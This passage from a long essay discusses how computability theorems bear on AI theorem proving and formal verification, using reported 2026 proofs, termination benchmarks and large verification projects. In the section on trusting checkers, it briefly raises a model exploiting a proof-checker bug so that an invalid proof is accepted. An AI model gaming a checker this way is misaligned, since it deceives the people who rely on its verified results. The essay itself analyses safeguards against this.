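- O4: The statements have a simple logical form, called Σ1, which shows in advance that brute force can establish them if they are true.

To avoid arguing about taste, they counted a question as significant if it appeared on an influential list. Their main example was the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Using such a list makes their prediction unusually easy to check.

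### Statements that a search can confirm, and statements that it can only refute

A Σ1 (sigma-one) statement has the form "some whole number has property P", where an algorithm can check whether a given number has P. An example is "There is an odd perfect number", where a perfect number is one that equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3. A program that tests 1, 3, 5 and so on will eventually find such a number if the statement is true, and will run forever if it is false.

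A Π1 (pi-one) statement says that every whole number has a checkable property. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, has this form. A search can disprove such a statement by finding a counterexample, but no number of successful cases proves it. Dean and Naibo pointed out that most famous open problems that can be expressed in terms of whole numbers are at least this complex.

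The Riemann hypothesis also belongs here, although it doesn't look like a statement about whole numbers. In its usual form, it says where a certain function of complex numbers, the zeta function, takes the value zero, and this controls how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Turing noticed that it has an equivalent form in arithmetic, and Georg Kreisel later found one that is Π1. In a version that Jeffrey Lagarias published in 2002, the hypothesis is true exactly if every whole number n from 1 upwards satisfies

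σ(n) ≤ H(n) + e^H(n) × ln H(n)

where σ(n) is the sum of the divisors of n and H(n) is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. For n = 12, the left side is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 6 + 12 = 28 and the right side is about 28.32, so the inequality holds, though not by much. A computer could test numbers this way for a million years without proving the hypothesis.

However, the claim that a statement has a proof from given axioms is itself Σ1, whatever the form of the statement, because a program can list all possible proofs and check each one. A search through proofs can therefore prove the Riemann hypothesis, if a proof exists, even though a search through numbers cannot. Dean and Naibo conceded that "nothing in principle rules out" a newspaper headline the next day announcing that an automated system had resolved a Millennium-style question in essentially this way. But they expected that such a point, if it ever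 came, "may still be a long way off".

### The successes up to 2025

The first of three cases supporting their observations was the Robbins problem from the 1930s, which is to determine whether three particular equations imply all the laws of Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Steve Winker showed by hand that it would be enough to prove that some x and y satisfy "x or y = x". In 1996, after eight days of rewriting equations, William McCune's program EQP found expressions for such an x and y, along with a 13-line derivation. EQP ordered its search by general settings such as the length of expressions, not by anything specific to Robbins's equations.

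The second case concerns Pythagorean triples, which are whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 with a² + b² = c². Ronald Graham offered $100 for settling whether there is an n for which every way of colouring the numbers from 1 to n red or blue leaves some triple in a single colour. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that the numbers up to 7,824 can be coloured without such a triple, but the numbers up to 7,825 cannot. They translated the question into a logical formula with 3,745 variables and ran a program that rules out large groups of colourings at a time. The proof takes up about 200 terabytes, so no human can read it.

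In the third case, a language model helped find a larger cap set, which is a collection of points whose coordinates are all 0, 1 or 2, with no three in a line. The problem is how large such a collection can be. In eight dimensions there are more than 10^1975 collections to consider. Google DeepMind's system FunSearch, which Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues described in 2024, used a language model to write short programs that rank the points. A fixed procedure then built a cap set by taking the highest-ranked points first, and FunSearch put the best programs back into the model's prompt. After about 2.5 million rounds, it had found a cap set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496.

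Dean and Naibo counted all three as brute force, because a general-purpose procedure generated and tested more candidates than any person could survey. That was a fair description of most results at the time. DeepMind's later system AlphaEvolve also searched for better constructions. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that a team tried it on 67 problems, and that it slightly improved the best known solution to 23 of them and matched it on 36.

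### What AI proved in 2026

By May 2026, systems of a different kind were settling open problems. The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) summarises work by George Tsoukalas and colleagues on a system in which language models propose proofs in a formal language and Lean, a proof assistant, checks every step. The system solved nine problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and proved 44 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS).

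In the same year, AI disproved the unit distance conjecture, an Erdős problem from 1946. Erdős conjectured that the maximum number of pairs among n points in the plane that can be exactly 1 apart grows more slowly than n^(1+ε) for every ε above zero. Although the disproof was a counterexample, a search through individual arrangements of points could not have found it. The conjecture concerns what happens as n grows without limit, so a disproof needs an argument that covers infinitely many values of n.

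In September the company Anthropic published a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is above 2. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in 1995, and mathematicians expected a formal version to take years. Anthropic reports that dozens of copies of its model Claude wrote the formal proof in 11 days, and that it has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. This doesn't count against Dean and Naibo, because the theorem was not an open question and they had expected machine checking of known proofs to become routine. But it made formal checking practical for new results.

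The first result on their list of significant questions came a few days later. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the Millennium problem asks whether a smooth flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in finite time. As Quanta Magazine reported, mathematicians at OpenAI announced on 8 September that 10,000 AI agents under their direction had found such a blow-up, and Lean confirmed the proof. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* notes that only one of the seven Millennium problems had been solved before. The result says that a certain kind of flow exists. A search might find a candidate, but showing that it blows up takes a proof, because no simulation can run all the way to infinite speed.

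On 6 October OpenAI released results on hundreds more open problems, and on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI published machine-generated proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. Like Fischer and Rabin's result, it is a theorem about the limits of computation. It means, roughly, that some polynomials that are easy to write down take an impractical number of additions and multiplications to compute.

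Hardly anyone expected the Riemann result. In August, under the headline *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, Scientific American had reported that Claude had made an advance on the distribution of primes but that the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, as saying that a week before the proof forecasters still predicted it for 2035. He added that earlier successes could be explained by AI solving famous problems that happened to suit it. That explanation is much weaker for the Riemann hypothesis, the problem that people had most often named in advance.

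### How the Riemann proof bears on the four observations

O1 is no longer true. The Riemann hypothesis is a Millennium Prize Problem, and Dean and Naibo had named it and Navier–Stokes as examples of problems that automation had not touched.

O4 also fails, because the hypothesis is equivalent to a Π1 statement and is true, so searching through cases could not have settled it. It is not the only exception. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) classifies the 372 results in OpenAI's October release and finds that only 78 (21 per cent) are counterexamples. Most of the others prove or disprove something general.

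O3 needs more careful treatment. Dean and Naibo listed methods that had historically resolved major questions and that automated systems lacked, such as reasoning by analogy, borrowing concepts from unrelated subjects and inventing new abstractions. Alpöge's announcement, quoted at length in *Re: Riemann* (Borretti, 2026), describes a proof that used methods of this kind. Two quite different ideas worked together in a simplified "toy" setting, and Alpöge steered the work towards the analogous situation for the real problem. From there, Alpöge wrote, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports the number theorist Filippo Nuccio as saying that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

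The proof does resemble brute force in its size. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean code, with no readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. But much of that length was unnecessary. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records that on 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length.

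All of this could still be called search, but language models and mathematicians both try many ideas and discard most of them. A logician who commented on the 2025 summary made this point, and accepted that complexity limits every AI but saw no reason why AI should not come to prove theorems substantially faster than people do. Dean and Naibo applied the term "brute force" to FunSearch, which included a language model. If the term covers any process of trial and error, it also covers human research, and O3 doesn't describe a limitation of machines.

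The remaining suggestion, O2, is that machines had solved only minor problems because of limits in principle. The theorems that were supposed to impose those limits did not change between 2024 and 2026, and neither did the basic design of the hardware, but the programs got better at finding proofs. The earlier pattern was therefore due to the methods of the time.

### Why worst-case hardness did not stop the provers

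Undecidability and the Fischer–Rabin bound both concern methods that must answer correctly for every statement. A theorem prover has a much easier task because it has to prove only one statement, even if it fails on others.

It also has a reliable way of telling when it has succeeded. Finding a proof may be arbitrarily hard, but checking one is decidable, and the work of checking grows with the length of the proof and involves no search. For the 76,000-line Riemann proof, Rubinstein ran six separate checkers, which took five hours in total. A language model can therefore guess wrong most of the time and still be useful, because the checker rejects its mistakes. Turing had said that the theorems limit machines that never err, whereas a guessing program paired with a strict checker errs constantly but outputs only the proofs that pass.

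The hard sentences that the theorems guarantee may also have little to do with the ones mathematicians study. In Fischer and Rabin's proof, the hard sentences encode enormous computations by arbitrary machines, and nobody would otherwise have reason to write them down. Dean and Naibo draw a comparison with primality testing, where numbers of the form 2^m − 1 have long been easier to test than numbers in general because a special method works for them. The statements that people find interesting might likewise form an easier subclass, or they might form a harder one, and nobody had a theory for determining which. Rabin had raised the same question in 1974.

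The weak step in the basic argument is therefore the third, which uses the difficulty of the general problem to estimate the difficulty of the problems people choose. On current evidence, that estimate was much too high for many of those problems. No theory yet explains why, or can be used to identify which open problems are out of reach. Some famous conjecture may have no proof of feasible length, in which case neither machines nor people will prove it.

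### What people did

People chose the problem in all of these cases. Alpöge had planned since student days to work on the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI's staff drew up the list of problems for the October release. Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher, decided to try Fermat's Last Theorem. No computability theorem requires a human to make this choice, and a program could produce a list of open problems. People choose because they own the machines and have opinions about which results are worth having.

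The amount of human guidance varied greatly. Alpöge worked with Claude for months and supplied a central analogy, so the Riemann proof is not evidence that machines could have found it alone. For Fermat, people supplied a known proof to follow and occasional instructions such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". In the first attempts, the agents lost track of what they had done and stopped collaborating well. The work succeeded after Peng's team moved it to a platform that tracked which theorems depended on which. In the Navier–Stokes case, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work, so how much the agents relied on human ideas is in dispute.

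The October release is better evidence about proofs found without human guidance. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the results to an internal model, and Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of them came from a single prompt to a single agent. A claim that a role needs a person fails when the work regularly gets done without one. Hundreds of results in one day meet that standard for the role of finding the proof, at least for the problems the model could solve.

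People also checked that the formal statement says what mathematicians mean by it. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but if someone has written the wrong definition there, the proof will be a valid proof of something else. The day after Alpöge's release, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified four things:

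1. The formal statement is correct. It was already part of Mathlib, the main shared library of Lean mathematics, and experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same output.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared the theorem with a file containing only Mathlib's version.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

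The fourth check guards against errors in Lean itself. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), published in September by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a bug that let Lean accept a short, bogus proof of the theorem. Lean's developers have since fixed it. Two of the checkers that the communities used on the Riemann proof come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

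Only the first check depended on human judgement about meaning, and it was easy here because the statement is short and old. Checking many statements is harder. About 42 per cent of the October results came with complete Lean proofs, but according to Leech and colleagues, nobody had confirmed four days after the release that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three of the proofs, and fourteen others had needed repairs.

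A proof checker cannot tell whether a formal definition matches the idea behind it, because nobody has written that idea in a formal language. This would be true even if the halting problem were solvable, so it has nothing to do with undecidability. A language model can also make the comparison, since it can read a definition and point out that it is wrong. People have the final word on what they meant, but they may not need to read every line to give it. AI has already taken over some of their other work. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow observed on the blog Computational Complexity in September 2026 that nobody needs to write Lean code by hand any longer, because AI can generate it.

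### How often the machines fail

The systems failed on most of the problems they attempted. The system that solved nine Erdős problems in May had attempted 353, and it settled 44 of 492 OEIS conjectures. By August the best model had settled 147 of the 492, or 30 per cent. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems for the October release and sorted the resulting 722 papers into 372 groups, a success rate of about 9 per cent. By OpenAI's count, the model fully solved 63 per cent of those 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27 per cent, so it fully solved roughly 6 per cent of the problems it tried.

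The model's failure on the other 94 per cent of problems doesn't reveal anything that humans can do and machines can't, because people had not solved these problems either. The failures also don't show that the problems are intractable, since Leech and colleagues estimate that the model spent only about three hours of ordinary computing on each result. The OEIS figure more than tripled in three months, while the theorems stayed the same.

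Dean and Naibo's 2024 paper claimed that AI "will not lead to a substantial reduction" in the difficulty of discovering proofs. Hundreds of solutions in a single release have since shown this to be wrong. A weaker claim, that settling a significant open question is difficult, still holds in the sense that most attempts fail and that the Riemann proof took an expert and a leading AI model months of work.

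### Proof and understanding

Mathematicians do not yet understand the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Rubinstein has written a guide to it with help from three AI systems, and the second version is 265 pages long. The guide derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, then reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses without proving any of them outright. The whole argument has been verified in Lean, but the guide does not yet explain it in the language of ordinary number theory. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist whom Torres cites, expects that distilling the ideas will take years. Interest in the proof is high. *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Plus Maths, 2026) describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about it.

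Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who holds a five-year grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, praised Anthropic's proof as an extraordinary achievement. But The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* also reports that he thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from it. Mathematicians already knew the theorem was true and why.

On 11 September 2026, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, issued a declaration titled "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". The signatories, including Terence Tao, accepted that AI can now solve major problems. They objected that AI companies were treating famous problems as a benchmark, when solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

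This argument differs from Hardy's, Rabin's, and Dean and Naibo's, and it needs no theorem about what machines cannot do. If the purpose of mathematics is for people to understand it, then people have a part in it even if machines find every proof, just as students with an excellent teacher still have to do their own learning. The argument depends on what we want mathematics for, so further AI proofs can't refute it. It also gives mathematicians less assurance than Hawking's remark did, because they could have a reason to understand mathematics without anyone paying them to do it.

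## Program verification: what Rice's theorem ruled out and what was verified

Proof assistants can check proofs about programs as well as numbers. In formal verification, programmers prove that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what it should do, on every possible input. Tests cover only the inputs that somebody tries. Rice's theorem seems to be a direct obstacle to formal verification, and some writers have cited it as a reason people must keep reviewing code.

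### The argument for keeping human reviewers

The argument has four steps:

1. Whether a program is correct depends on what it computes, so correctness is a semantic property.
2. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide such a property for all programs.
3. So no tool can verify software in general.
4. So people have to keep reviewing it.

Teaching materials often put the first three steps in strong terms. *Rice's theorem*, a set of University of Bristol lecture notes, says that telling what a program does from its source code is "either trivial or impossible". The Alignment Forum's entry on the theorem, *Rice's Theorem*, concludes that in general the best we can do is "simply run the program". An online programming text, also called *Rice's Theorem*, comes close to the fourth step. It states that "No tool can examine arbitrary code and guarantee it finds all security vulnerabilities", and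 gives this as the reason standard practice combines automated analysis with testing, code review and runtime protections.

That is sensible advice, but the theorem doesn't support the part about people. A human reviewer can't be sure of finding every vulnerability in arbitrary code either, so the symmetry objection applies. Programmers also rarely need to check arbitrary code. They want to check a particular program written for a purpose, and the theorem doesn't rule out proving that program correct. A reader who missed this distinction would have expected tools to verify only toy examples, with people still reviewing every important program.

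The Substack post by hisohan against "perfect coding agents" illustrates the theorem with a program that assigns chores to three flatmates. The program passes all 12 of its tests, yet over nine weeks it gives Alice 28 chores, Bob 26 and Cara 9. This failure has nothing to do with undecidability, because anyone can detect the unfairness by running the program for the 63 days and comparing the three totals, as hisohan did. The tests missed it because none of them included a definition of "fair". If somebody had specified that no flatmate may do more than 25 of the 63 chores, a computer would have caught the error in a fraction of a second.

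The post also claims that we must either search through every possibility or accept bugs. Formal verification is a third option, because a proof can cover infinitely many cases without trying any of them.

### Analysers that may answer "don't know"

A sound analyser is consistent with Rice's theorem because it gives no answer for some programs. One common design computes the range of values each variable can take, without running the program. Suppose an array has ten slots, numbered 0 to 9. Reading outside them is a type of memory error that attackers often exploit. Suppose also that a variable i starts at 0 and grows by 1 on each pass of a loop, which continues only while i is below 10. The analyser calculates that i stays between 0 and 9 inside the loop, so reading slot i there is safe on every input.

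Now suppose the program reads slot x − y, where x and y are always equal and lie between 0 and 9. The program always reads slot 0, so it is safe. But an analyser that tracks only each variable's range calculates that x − y lies between −9 and 9. It cannot rule out a negative slot, so it reports a possible error. A better analyser could certify this program by also tracking which variables are equal, but Rice's theorem implies that every sound analyser that always stops will fail to certify some safe program.

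The programmer, however, can change the program. A commenter on LWN, a Linux news site, argued in 2006 that people who write such checkers need not worry much about Rice's theorem, because we want code to be "obviously correct" as well as correct. If code takes a long analysis to prove safe, the next person to edit it will probably break it, so a false alarm is a reason to write simpler code. Type systems, which many programming languages use to rule out errors such as adding a number to a list, also reject some programs that would have run without error, and programmers learn to write ones that pass.

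### Proving that a loop ends

A ranking function is a quantity, like 2x + y for the two-variable loop in the first section, that falls on every pass and cannot fall forever. Some loops need a combination of several. Take this one, where x and y are whole numbers:

```
while x > 0:
    x = x - y
    y = y + 1
```

If x starts at 5 and y at −2, the values change as follows:

| After pass | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
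|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 5 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 2 | −2 |
| y | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The loop ends after seven passes, but x rises before it falls, so x alone is not a ranking function. The proof splits the run into two phases. While y is 0 or less, 1 − y is positive and falls by 1 on every pass, so the first phase must end. From then on y is at least 1, so x falls by at least 1 on every pass until the loop stops. This argument works for every starting pair, including those for which the loop would take too long to run.

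A program can find such a proof by trying simple expressions and checking each one against the body of the loop with algebra. In the mid-2000s Byron Cook, Andreas Podelski and Andrey Rybalchenko built a tool called Terminator at Microsoft Research that assembled termination proofs piece by piece. It looked for a route round a loop that its argument did not yet cover, searched for a ranking function for that route, added it to the argument and repeated the process. If no uncovered route remained, the proof was complete. Terminator worked on Windows device drivers, the programs through which an operating system controls hardware. This work changed Vardi's mind about unsolvability.

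### Language models on termination problems

Terminator and its successors are specialised tools. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) tested whether general-purpose language models could do the same job. It used all 2,328 problems from the termination category of SV-COMP 2025, a yearly competition for verification tools. Each problem is a C program. About two-thirds stop on every input, and the rest run forever on at least one.

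A contestant answers "terminates", "does not terminate" or "unknown". With "does not terminate" it must also supply a witness, which describes an endless path through the program, and a separate tool checks that the path is possible. The competition scores answers as follows:

| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Correct "terminates" | +2 |
| Correct "does not terminate" with a valid witness | +1 |
| "Unknown", or correct "does not terminate" with an invalid witness | 0 |
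| Wrong "does not terminate" | −16 |
| Wrong "terminates" | −32 |

Under these rules, answering "terminates" is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 32/34, or about 94 per cent, so a contestant has to know when to abstain. To decide when a model should abstain, the researchers sampled ten answers from it and kept the verdict only if all the definite answers agreed. Otherwise they recorded "unknown".

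| Model | Score with ten answers | "Unknown" with ten answers | Correct "does not terminate" verdicts with a valid witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3,520 | 3% | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3,448 | 8% | 40.7% |
| CWM | 3,129 | 22% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,895 | 23% | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o | 546 | 30% | 27.3% |

GPT-5 and Claude would have placed second and third in the competition, behind the tool PROTON and ahead of the actual runner-up, UAutomizer. The comparison is uneven because the tools had 15 minutes of processor time per problem and the models probably cost more to run. Abstaining helped the weaker models most. On single answers, Qwen3-32B scored only 225 and GPT-4o scored −5,145.

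Agreement among ten answers is still not a proof. Even the best model supplied a valid witness for only about two-fifths of the non-terminating programs it identified correctly. Most failed witnesses were in the right format but described a path that the checking tool rejected. The competition also doesn't require a proof for a "terminates" verdict, so a high score doesn't mean that a model could have proved its verdicts. Anyone relying on those verdicts would have to trust them, much as they would trust a human reviewer's opinion.

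The models did better on a simpler kind of evidence. For 40 short programs that can run forever, the researchers asked for a formula describing exactly which inputs make them do so, such as "x is negative and y is zero". Claude's first answer was right 87 per cent of the time, and 77 per cent on another 40 programs that involve products and squares. In the competition's own format, Claude scored 80 per cent on the first 40 programs, about twice its rate on the full set, so much of the difficulty probably lies in longer or more complicated programs. GPT-5's wrong verdicts were concentrated in programs that run several threads at once, and it made almost no errors on ordinary loops, arrays and recursion.

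Sultan and colleagues point out that language models still did worse than specialised solvers on some decidable problems, such as finding values that make a logical formula true. On termination, which is undecidable, the models nearly matched the best tool. Decidability was therefore a poor guide to how well these models would do. One likely reason is that people wrote many of the competition's programs to do something useful, whereas designers of logic puzzles for solvers often make them hard on purpose.

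### Proofs written alongside the code

An analyser has to find its own argument for why a program is safe, whereas a proof assistant only has to check an argument, which somebody else can write. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists CompCert, a realistic C compiler with a 2005 correctness proof in Rocq, among the method's early successes. The proof rules out mistakes in the compiler's translation of a program into instructions for a chip.

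The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs may do. Kleppmann (2025) reports in *Prediction* that, as of 2009, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C, and the proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle. That is 23 lines of proof and half a day's work for each line of code. Kleppmann guesses that only a few hundred people could write such proofs. For most software, proofs would have cost more than the bugs did.

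After seL4, nobody could reasonably argue from Rice's theorem that machines would never check a correctness proof for a real operating system kernel. Almost all software still had no such proof, and human reviewers continued to work as before, but this was because proofs were expensive, and they could become cheaper.

Verification began to take less human work when language models learned to write proofs. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, written when Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code was new, reports that the agent could complete many complex steps on its own but still needed an expert as "project manager". In December 2025 Kleppmann also thought a specialist had to guide the process, but he expected full automation within a few years.

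### The proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a collaboration with the verification company Theorem. The team took 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs use) from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by fuzzing, which means running a small test program repeatedly on random or slightly altered inputs and checking for crashes. Fuzzing can't establish that a library has no bugs.

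The project turned these tests into theorems. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the theorems state that each of 239 compiled test programs exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check the programmer built into the code). Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq checked them.

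The number of possible inputs of up to 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so no machine could test them all. The proofs succeed because the programs are safe for reasons that somebody can state.

*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports a total that would take a person more than five years to read at one line a second without sleep. A typical compiled program had 18,000 instructions for RISC-V chips and needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 lines per instruction, according to *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), an article on the Russian technology news site OpenNET.

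Attempts at proof also exposed errors. OpenNET reports that Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One bug, in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, made the program write past the end of a block of memory on certain inputs.

These theorems rule out crashes and failed assertions, but a library that always returned the wrong answer could still satisfy them. The team also tried more demanding specifications. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, conforms to the public standard for its data format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that it matches a formal description of how Python behaves. The team then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the interpreter and real Python. The results agreed in 99.95 per cent of cases, and the remaining differences were known edge cases.

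Other groups soon verified even stronger properties. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents at Google DeepMind verified libsignal, the code behind the encrypted messenger Signal. The agents proved security properties of the protocol for the compiled program, including forward secrecy, which means that an attacker who steals today's keys still cannot read yesterday's messages. A fuzzer can't test for forward secrecy, because a program can leak its secrets without crashing.

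### What people still had to supply

Rocq checked every step, so nobody had to read the 180 million lines. People contributed the property, the model of the machine and the checker.

For the 123 libraries, specifying the property took little work because programmers had already written the fuzz tests, the project converted them automatically, and nearly everyone wants software that doesn't crash. Specifying Signal took more thought. Chaudhuri and colleagues used a human-guided agent to write the specifications, and a team of autonomous agents then produced proofs that had to match the approved text. The proofs were about 6.5 million lines long and relied on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the chip, a ratio of 250 to 1. *libshrincs* (2026), a verified implementation of a signature scheme for Bitcoin, used a similar division of work. Language models wrote most of the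 proofs, and human reviewers could concentrate on whether the definitions and assumptions were right.

Some programs have no written specification to verify them against. Python has a reference manual but no precise definition, so Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had AI agents translate the standard Python interpreter into Lean, function by function. The agents tested each translation on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it. AI agents also did the reviewing, and a function counted as finished only when a second agent, which had not written it, checked the work and agreed. By November, 4,071 functions had passed, about 16 per cent of the interpreter, and the proofs had led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that could crash Python or corrupt its memory.

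Language models can also look for bugs in which software breaks an unstated rule about how it should work. Such bugs rarely cause a crash or any other failure that automated tools detect. In Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), researchers tried four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest worked best. A model can therefore suggest what a program was probably supposed to do, although the program's owners may want something else.

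A proof about a program also assumes something about the machine that runs it. The 123-library proofs concern a mathematical model of a RISC-V chip and of Linux. OpenNET notes that they do not cover several threads running together, code that the program loads while running, or faulty hardware. The original seL4 proof covered C code, so users also had to trust the compiler. Recent projects avoid this by verifying the compiled program. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives this as a main reason for working on instructions for x86, the kind of chip in most desktop computers. Language models and human experts worked together on the x86 proof, which covers an entire Linux program.

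A model of a program can also differ from the program. *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes how engineers verified a rule that keeps blockchain accounts able to pay their fees. They began before anyone had written the code and found a flaw in the design while trying to prove it sound. Their theorem was about a simplified model, so they later needed another proof that the real C++ function behaved the same way.

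*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) tests how far such a guarantee extends by using Claude to fuzz a version of zlib that came with a Lean proof. In 105 million runs, the fuzzing found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find two bugs, both in parts that the proofs did not cover. One was a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs depend on.

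Finally, people have to trust the checker. Kleppmann wrote that it is "virtually impossible" to sneak an invalid proof past a checker, because it is a small program that is itself verified. This was too optimistic for Lean, since the 2026 bug let it accept a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide for mathematicians, still treats Lean code as an important sign that a result is right, but recommends further tests when an AI wrote the code. A model that searches hard for anything the checker will accept might find a bug that no honest user would encounter. Running several independent checkers, as the Lean community did for the Riemann proof, makes it much less likely that such a bug will let an invalid proof through.

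### Kleppmann's prediction a year later

Kleppmann predicted that AI would make formal verification cheap enough to become mainstream. The hard part would then be the specification, where people would have to check that the properties they had proved were the ones they cared about. He expected AI to help with specifications too, though some subtleties might be lost in translation.

The forecast about proof-writing came true within a year. A method that had taken 20 person-years for one kernel produced proofs for 123 libraries in a single project, though of a much weaker property. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) also report in *The proof is in the spec* that "the bottleneck has moved to specification, modeling" and the choice of assumptions. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells this expertise, so they have an interest in making this claim, but the division of labour in the Signal project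 fits their account.

Tolmach and Klaus discuss a case in which Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, asked an AI model to formalise one of the company's software packages. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but point out that such a run doesn't establish that the code is correct. A checked proof covers only the formal model and the properties that a person or an AI wrote down.

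But specification is not hard for every program. Memory safety means the same thing for every C library, and a compression format has a public standard. Specification is hardest when only a program's owners know its purpose, as with the chore scheduler. Verification is not yet mainstream, since most of the projects above come from AI companies, security firms and specialists. Kleppmann expected programmers' habits to be the last obstacle, and one year is too short to test that.

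### Why Rice's theorem still stands

The systems above can fail to find a proof, and people choose which programs to give them, so none is the perfect checker that Rice's theorem rules out. The systems can also repair a faulty program and prove the new version correct, whereas the theorem's hypothetical checker can only judge the program it is given.

Checking a proof that a program is correct is decidable, even though correctness itself is not. One encyclopedia article on *Rice's theorem* makes this point and notes that we can require programs to come with proofs and accept only those whose proofs pass.

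In exchange, we must reject some correct programs. One example is a program that searches for a contradiction in Rocq's own logic and stops if it finds one. If the logic is consistent, this program runs forever, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem Rocq cannot prove that it does. Rejecting it would do little harm, since hardly anyone needs such a program.

The verification projects refute the claim that people must read code because no tool can establish that it is safe. Rocq established the safety of 239 programs with proofs that nobody could read in full. People still review code because most software has no proof and reading it is one of the usual ways to catch mistakes. But Rice's theorem doesn't guarantee that this work will last, and there may be less of it as proofs become easier to produce.

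The narrower claim that somebody has to decide what the software is for still holds, but it does not depend on Rice's theorem.

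## The busy beaver problem: humans and AI on the halting problem itself

The busy beaver problem covers every possible program of a given size. Programmers can explain why most software stops, but nobody designed most of these programs. That makes the problem an especially fair test of the claim that people can tell whether a program halts when machines cannot.

The programs are Turing machines, each of which has a fixed number of states and works on an endless tape of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At each step, the machine reads one cell. The symbol there and the machine's current state determine whether it halts and, if not, what it writes in the cell, whether it moves left or right, and which state comes next. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó defined S(n) as the largest number of steps taken by any n-state machine that halts when started on a tape of 0s. The first four values are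 1, 6, 21 and 107.

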